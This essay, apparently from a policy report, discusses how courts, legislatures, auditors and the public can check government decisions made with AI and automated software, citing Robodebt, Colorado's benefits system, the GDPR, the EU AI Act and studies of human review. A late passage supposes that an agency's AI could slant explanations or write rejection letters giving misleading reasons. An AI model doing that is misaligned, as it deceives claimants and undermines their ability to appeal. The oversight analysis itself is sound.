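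An auditor can repeat a random sample of decisions instead of all of them. If an agency secretly used the wrong model in 1% of cases, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those cases. The auditor needs access to the model's weights, which a supplier may refuse to provide, and the agency must not know in advance which cases the auditor will pick.

Any of these methods has to cover the instructions and documents the model received as well as its weights. The White House could make an asylum model stricter by adding one sentence to its instructions, without changing the hash of the weights.

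A hash also changes completely when a single number in the model changes, so it cannot show whether the change matters. Caputo suggests legal rules for this. An agency would keep a dossier on each AI system with its purpose, test results and version history. An update that effectively amends the rule the system applies would require new legal process, much as an amended regulation does. Judges would defer to an agency's use of AI to the extent that the agency has properly audited the system. Proof of the version would let a judge check that the model in the dossier was the one used in the case.

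### A correct proof of an unlawful debt

Cryptographic proofs would not have revealed that Robodebt was illegal. The Australian government could have committed to its averaging rule in 2015 and published a valid proof that each debt followed it. Officials would probably have cited those proofs to journalists as evidence that the system worked.

The commitments could still have helped the claimants. Every demand would have carried the same code, so when the tribunal rejected averaging in March 2017, anyone with that code on their letter could have known that the ruling applied to them too. The government could not have pretended that each case was different. Claimants would still have had to hear about the ruling, and a court would have had to order the government to act on it.

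The law also matters in Estonia, because connecting the register to the tracker lets people see the searches but does not settle which ones the state should be allowed to make. After the bank statement affair, the finance ministry drafted amendments to limit and clarify the agencies' access. Madise said in ERR's *Justice chancellor* that parliament must weigh each kind of access separately and write it into law as a clear exception to banking secrecy.

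### What a hostile owner can do

A government that owns the databases can usually undo the separation between them. According to Via Baltica, in the summer of the bank statement affair Estonians were arguing about a law to create what critics called a super-database. A parliament can pass such a law, replace the auditor who holds a key, or exempt the security services from the access log. For this reason, Stanger wants independent bodies such as libraries to own public AI systems. That may work for local archives but not for tax records, which a state cannot hand to a library.

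Defenders of these designs can accept all this and still argue that the designs make abuse slower, more expensive and easier to see. The argument is good for casual abuse, since Estonian officials who look up a neighbour risk exposure if the database is one of the 22. It is also fairly good for cases where an agency exceeds its powers while the rest of the government still obeys the law, as happened when the police lost access to the enforcement register.

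This design is weakest against a government that controls the legislature, the auditor and the data centres. Even that government would have to pass a law, dismiss somebody or stop publishing proofs, and people could notice any of these. The Dutch population register had no comparable obstacle in 1940. A warning is useful only if people who can act on it are still free to do so. In Estonia, a constitutional watchdog, a bank and the parliament were free to act, and the Financial Intelligence Unit lost its access within weeks.

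## How courts, legislatures and citizens can contest decisions made with AI

Colorado was much slower than Estonia to correct an unlawful practice. Its benefits software applied an illegal income limit to women with breast or cervical cancer who were on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. A Denver newspaper reported the problem in May 2005, but the state did not fix the code until March 2007.

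To change a rule like this, a challenge has to get from the person harmed to someone who can change the rule for everyone. Often it stops earlier because the person never learns what the software did, a reviewer trusts the software, a ruling covers only one case, or the government ignores the ruling.

### Programmers as accidental lawmakers

The Colorado case comes from *Technological Due Process*, a 2008 law article by Danielle Citron that much later work builds on. Traditionally, an American agency making a rule usually had to publish a draft and take comments, and an agency applying a rule to someone had to give that person notice and a hearing. Citron argues that software makes and applies rules at the same time, often with neither protection.

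Programmers changed the rules when they translated them into code, usually by mistake. Colorado's benefits system refused food stamps to people with permanent disabilities and asked applicants whether they were beggars. It made as many as 11,000 errors a month. Staff who saw that a result was wrong could not change the code, so they entered false information to get the right one. Officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for working around the faults.

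Citron proposed several remedies:

- Every system should keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision.
- Hearing officers should learn that computers make mistakes, and explain in writing any reliance on one.
- Agencies should publish the source code, with exceptions for public safety.
- Independent experts should write test cases, and agencies should run them before launch and after every change of policy.
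- Members of the public should be able to comment on a system's design.

Testing was probably the best of these. When reviewers gave Texas's benefits system six food stamp cases in 2007, it got four wrong. Publishing code would help less with a language model, because nobody can find the eligibility rule by reading the model's billions of numbers. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), which Citron wrote with Ryan Calo, describes how missing audit trails still made it hard to find out why a system had cut someone's benefits.

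### Who pays to find the fault

Even with a hearing, a claimant may need an expert to work out what the software did. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the value of an extra procedure against its cost. If *p* is the chance that the procedure corrects an error, *V* the amount at stake and *C* the cost, the procedure is worth having when:

*pV* > *C*

Citron wants courts deciding whether to have an expert examine government software to count everyone a fault would affect, not only the person bringing the case. Suppose an expert would charge $40,000 to examine the software behind a $3,000 benefit cut, and has a 50% chance of finding a fault. The expected gain for that one person is only $1,500, so a judge would probably refuse the examination. If the same fault affected 5,000 people, the expected gain would be $7.5 million.

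A class action, in which one case covers everyone in the same position, is a practical way to contest decisions made with AI. In 2012 disabled adults in Idaho sued after the state cut their care budgets. Officials at first refused to reveal the formula behind the cuts, calling it a trade secret. It turned out that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of the records it meant to build the formula from, because they had so many problems. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula violated due process, in a case covering about 4,000 people. Even with lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union, the plaintiffs took four years to win that ruling.

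Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that individuals need their own right to challenge a decision, in addition to regulation of systems as a whole. One of their models is the American law on credit card billing disputes. A customer who disputes a charge in time does not have to pay it while the card company investigates, and the company has to answer by a deadline. A similar rule for government debts would have helped many Robodebt victims, because delay would have been at the department's expense rather than theirs.

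### Rights in Europe and the United States

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. A company that makes such a decision under a contract or with the person's consent must let that person get human review, give their side and contest the result. If a national law authorises the decision, as is common in government, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

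Germany's tax law has an inexpensive and sensible safeguard. Software can assess a tax return without an official reading it, but the form must have a space where taxpayers can explain why an official should read it. Taxpayers can also object to the assessment afterwards.

An agency might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an official sign every decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In February 2025, the court ruled on the case of an Austrian who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that people are entitled to an understandable account of how the system used their data, and that handing over a formula is not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the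 information to a regulator or court, which decides what to disclose.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a human uses an AI system's output to make a decision about them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including granting, cutting and reclaiming public benefits.

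It is less clear when people can use this right. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law of July 2026, postponed many of the Act's duties. The rules on classifying and running the listed high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so read literally, it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply yet, so a claimant who demanded an explanation today could expect a dispute over whether the right applies yet.

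Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for systems already on the market, which runs until August 2030 for those that public authorities use. The AI Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules people wrote, so Robodebt and MiDAS would probably fall outside the Act, though the GDPR would cover both.

American due process predates AI and applies whatever technology the government uses. The government must give notice and some kind of hearing before or after it takes away a person's liberty or property, including a benefit they already receive. Official guidance on AI adds little that a claimant can enforce. Bellovin's *Contestability* quotes a White House instruction to provide "timely human consideration and potential remedy", but only "where practicable". A 2025 memorandum replaced that instruction with a similar one for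 high-impact uses.

| | When it applies | What the person gets | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Software alone makes a decision with serious effects | Human review and a chance to contest, or safeguards in national law | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Someone relies on a listed high-risk system | An explanation | August 2026 on paper, more likely December 2027 in practice |
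| US due process | Government takes liberty or property | Notice and a hearing | For decades |

The AI Act covers more decisions than Article 22 of the GDPR but gives people a weaker right, because the explanation they can demand does not change the decision. The American right provides a hearing, but people applying for a new benefit may not have that right.

### Registers with most of the systems missing

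People can use these rights only if they know that software was involved. Public registers are supposed to help, but the older ones left out most systems. In October 2024, more than three years after the childcare benefits scandal brought down the Dutch government, the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that 70 government organisations used or were testing 433 AI systems, and that only 5% were in the national algorithm register.

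Britain made its register compulsory for central government departments in February 2024. By January 2025 it had 33 entries, according to parliament's Public Accounts Committee. A National Audit Office survey in 2023 had already found 74 AI systems in use. The two counts differ somewhat in scope, but the register was clearly missing many systems. The American inventory has far more entries, though they often lack the details a claimant would need.

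The EU is building a shared database of high-risk AI systems. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* records that negotiators restored compulsory registration in May 2026, after a proposal to weaken it. Police and immigration systems go in a section the public cannot read.

Even a complete register would mostly help journalists and campaign groups, since someone who has just lost a benefit is unlikely to search it. It would be more useful to that person if the decision letter named the system and linked to its entry.

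### Do human reviewers catch mistakes?

Many of these rights lead to a person reviewing the case. In Colorado, California and Texas, staff reviewed the software's decisions before they became final, but Citron found that huge numbers of errors still got through. She blames automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* argues that adding human review to even a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes.

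This can happen even if reviewers are fairly good. Suppose the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases. Reviewers correct a share *c* of its errors but also overturn a share *w* of its correct decisions. The error rate after review is:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

If the software is wrong 5% of the time, and reviewers correct half of its errors but overturn 5% of its correct decisions, review raises the error rate from 5% to 7.25%. The same reviewers do much better on appeals, because people who appeal are more likely to have a good case. If 40% of the appealed decisions are wrong, review cuts that to 23%. Agencies should probably spend more of their staff's time on appeals and less on approving every decision the software makes.

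Experiments have found mixed evidence on how good reviewers are. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked people in the Netherlands to decide on teachers' contracts, with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the largest of their three studies, 1,345 civil servants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. But the study took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made Dutch officials unusually suspicious of software.

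Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied decisions at a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had made the software show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They also had the details of the call and the family's records as evidence.

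In 2025 the European Commission's research centre published an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions. They were as likely to follow an AI system that discriminated as one that was fair.

Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly determined whether a judge saw a risk score in 1,891 criminal cases. Seeing the score did not significantly improve the judge's bail decisions. Letting the score or a language model decide alone would have made them worse, though the language model they tested is now old.

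Language models can be very helpful when they are right, so there is more to gain or lose from relying on them. Jennah Gosciak and colleagues gave caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits difficult questions about food stamps. Caseworkers got 49% right without a chatbot, and suggestions from one that was at least 96% accurate raised this by 27 percentage points. But on the easier questions, a wrong suggestion cut the caseworkers' accuracy by about two-thirds.

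Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all been trained to use AI. Doctors who saw unaltered ChatGPT advice scored 85% on diagnosis, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73%. The sample is small and doctors are not benefits officials, but the result suggests that the kind of training Citron recommends will not solve the problem alone.

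### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight required. He also thinks the policies cause harm, because an agency can defend a bad system by pointing to the human who checks it. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on a caseworker with a few minutes per file instead of the managers who bought the software.

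Green would require an agency to justify why an algorithm is suitable for a decision and to produce evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the system before the agency could use it.

The Allegheny result shows that human oversight is sometimes useful, and an agency with similar evidence could use it under Green's test. His proposal also addresses the Robodebt problem better than human review does, since careful staff applying an unlawful averaging rule would still have produced unlawful debts. But someone has to enforce the proposal, and a council that approves systems too quickly to examine them would shield an agency from blame much as an overworked caseworker does.

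### One model update under Caputo's rules

Caputo's proposals for AI in agencies also try to put the check on the system instead of the caseworker. Suppose a supplier retires the model that a federal agency uses to recommend decisions on disability claims. The agency runs the old model and its replacement on the same 10,000 past claims:

| Approvals recommended | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
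| Physical conditions (8,000 claims) | 3,200 (40%) | 3,280 (41%) |
| Mental conditions (2,000 claims) | 700 (35%) | 540 (27%) |
| All claims | 3,900 (39%) | 3,820 (38.2%) |

The agency would enter these results in a dossier on the model, along with the model's known weaknesses, the supplier's restrictions and the name of the official responsible. The dossier would also record how often staff overrule the model. Caputo wants the dossier to become part of the official record that courts review.

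Next, the agency asks whether the change is material. Caputo's test covers effects on particular groups and changes in the factors that drive the results, as well as the overall approval rate. That rate has barely moved, but at 100,000 claims a year with the same mix, about 1,600 fewer people with mental conditions would get a recommendation for approval. The agency would therefore have to announce the change and explain its expected effects. If it looked only at the overall rate, it could install the new model without telling anyone.

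It is less clear how much procedure should follow. Caputo calls notice and an explanation lighter than full rulemaking, but he also wants an update that effectively amends a rule to go through the existing amendment process. The supplier may withdraw the old model long before that process ends, so the agency could send mental health claims to staff in the meantime.

Finally, a rejected claimant with depression sues. If an independent auditor has confirmed that the agency tested the model properly, the judge presumes that the technical part of the decision was reasonable. The claimant can still win by identifying a specific flaw, and she can start with the fall from 35% to 27%. The fall does not prove her case, because the old model may have approved too many people. Doctors would have to examine a sample of the claims on which the models disagree.

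Without the breakdown by condition, she would have no evidence to cite. The agency therefore has a good deal of power if it chooses which groups to report and how large a change counts as material. An outside body should make at least some of those choices.

Caputo suggests three kinds of auditor: units inside agencies, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and inspectors general, and a central reviewer, possibly in the White House budget office. Of these, only the GAO works for Congress. Judges should be reluctant to defer to an audit by someone the president can dismiss for unwelcome findings.

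Caputo warns against automatically cancelling every decision the model influenced if the claimant wins, since that could leave millions of people waiting. A court could instead order the agency to redo the mental health claims. He also notes that correcting a model would change how it treats all later claimants, while correcting one of thousands of human officials on appeal may not even change that official's next decision.

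### Would AI make government easier to inspect?

Caputo thinks AI could give overseers some of the time and expertise they need to check an agency's reasoning. A congressional aide could ask how a pollution rule's benefits would change under a different assumption about future harm and get an answer with references to the record. A claimant could get a letter listing the missing medical evidence instead of a standard rejection.

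Caputo's proposal depends on the cost of oversight growing more slowly than the complexity of government. He admits that it fails if auditing a system twice as complex costs twice as much, because its dossiers would then be another layer of paperwork. Nobody has yet run such a scheme across a government, so it is too early to tell whether costs would grow slowly enough.

The agency would also control many of the tools. Its chatbot could emphasise a rule's benefits and play down the alternatives without saying anything false. A model that writes rejection letters could give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision, or one that discourages an appeal. Caputo answers that officials already do this, and suggests that outsiders check a sample of the explanations against the record. Giving claimants their whole file in machine-readable form would be safer still, because a legal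 aid group could then examine it with a different model.

The effect of unequal access to AI is harder to judge. Companies can afford better models and people who know how to use them. Caputo argues that ordinary people may still gain more, because companies already have lawyers and experts. This is convincing for a benefits appeal, where a free chatbot may be much better than no help, but less so for public consultations, where a company could use AI to send thousands of comments that seem to come from ordinary people.

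Better tools for claimants could also overwhelm the tribunals. Suppose an agency makes a million decisions a year and 2% of people appeal. A tribunal that can hear 30,000 cases a year can keep up with those 20,000 appeals. If AI makes appealing so easy that 10% do it, the backlog grows by 70,000 cases a year, and claimants with strong cases wait in the same queue as everyone else. A government that automates its decisions should expect to spend some of the savings on more judges.

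### Secret systems

Decisions made with AI are harder to contest when the system is secret. Rozenshtein describes the "double black box", a term from Ashley Deeks, a law professor who has worked as a White House lawyer. The inner box is the AI system, whose reasoning even its designers cannot fully explain. The outer box is official secrecy, which keeps courts, most of Congress and the public from examining how the government uses the system. Opening one box is not enough, because a judge with security clearance may not understand the model, and an expert who could test it may not have clearance.

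The American No Fly List shows how secrecy can make government decisions hard to challenge, even without advanced AI. According to Citron, more than half of the tens of thousands of name matches sent to the government's screening centre between 2003 and January 2006 were misidentifications. For years the government would not tell people whether they were on the list. In 2014 a federal judge in Oregon ruled that this violated due process, and the government began telling American citizens and residents their status, sometimes with a summary of the reasons.

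Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, sued the government for putting him on the No Fly List. The government removed him and argued that this ended the case. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously let his lawsuit continue because the government had not shown that it would keep him off the list. The Australian government used a similar tactic with Robodebt, its automated welfare debt scheme, cutting debts to zero before a judge could rule on them.

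Deeks has suggested treating the riskiest national security AI somewhat like covert action. For a covert operation, the president must approve a written finding and report it to the congressional intelligence committees. Under a similar rule for AI, a few legislators would learn that a system exists, though they would still need staff who could evaluate it. They would also have to be told before the system is used, since an automated cyberattack could be over in minutes.

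Rozenshtein proposes an independent inspector general for AI with technical staff and access to classified systems. He would also give courts their own experts and revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could send regular updates to congressional committees or answer subpoenas automatically. They also ask whether one AI system could audit another without revealing the secrets it holds, which might make up for the shortage of experts with security clearance. Nobody has shown that such systems would work.

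In 2025 the US House of Representatives announced that thousands of its staff would get Microsoft's Copilot. Staff can use it to help them read long reports, but it doesn't give them access to reports that an agency refuses to hand over.

### When the government ignores its overseers

Inspectors general are the easiest overseers for a president to remove. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email. That September, Judge Ana Reyes found that he had broken a law requiring him to give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons. She did not reinstate them, partly because he could then have given the notice and dismissed them again. An inspector general for AI would be just as easy to remove unless the courts allowed stronger protection, which looks unlikely after *Slaughter*.

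Congress can demand documents and testimony, but if an official refuses, it usually has to file a slow lawsuit or rely on the Justice Department to prosecute. In April 2019 a House committee summoned Donald McGahn, a former lawyer in President Trump's White House. He did not testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office.

Congress's power over money is stronger. Rozenshtein worries that a president would veto any law restricting presidential AI, but most agency funding runs out unless Congress renews it, and either chamber can refuse. Withholding money works well against a billion-dollar surveillance platform, but less well against software that suppliers sell for a dollar, which an agency can run from its general budget.

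A court's power over the government depends partly on whether the government needs its approval to act. Prosecutors cannot get a conviction without a judge, so if a judge rejects an AI system's evidence, they usually have to comply. But an agency that deducts a debt from somebody's benefits already has the money, and the court has to make the agency repay it. Judges can fine or jail officials for contempt, though the marshals who carry out judges' orders work for the Justice Department.

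Open defiance of court rulings is still unusual, but resistance is common. In July 2025, the Washington Post examined lawsuits against the second Trump administration. Judges had ruled against the administration in 165 cases, and in 57 of those, plaintiffs or judges had accused officials of defying the ruling or frustrating the court's oversight. Some of these accusations concerned delay or incomplete information. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could comply with court orders automatically, but an administration willing to disobey a judge could switch that feature off.

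Courts can also find it hard to protect people who have not sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that federal judges generally cannot block a policy for everyone when an order covering only the plaintiffs would be enough to protect them. A claimant who sues alone over a faulty model is therefore now less likely to stop an agency from using it on others. Class actions remain available, and so far judges can still set aside an unlawful agency rule, as Sooknanan did with SAVE.

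Public pressure sometimes works faster than courts or legislatures. In August 2020, after school exams in England were cancelled because of the pandemic, the exam regulator used an algorithm to set students' final grades. It lowered about 39% of the grades teachers had proposed. Students protested outside the education ministry, and the government dropped the algorithm and used the teachers' grades four days after the results came out.

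The students had no better legal rights than people on benefits. But they all got their results on the same morning, knew what their teachers expected and could compare grades with their friends. They also had angry parents who voted. Robodebt's victims got their letters over several years, and most had no way of knowing that thousands of others had received letters based on the same wrong calculation.
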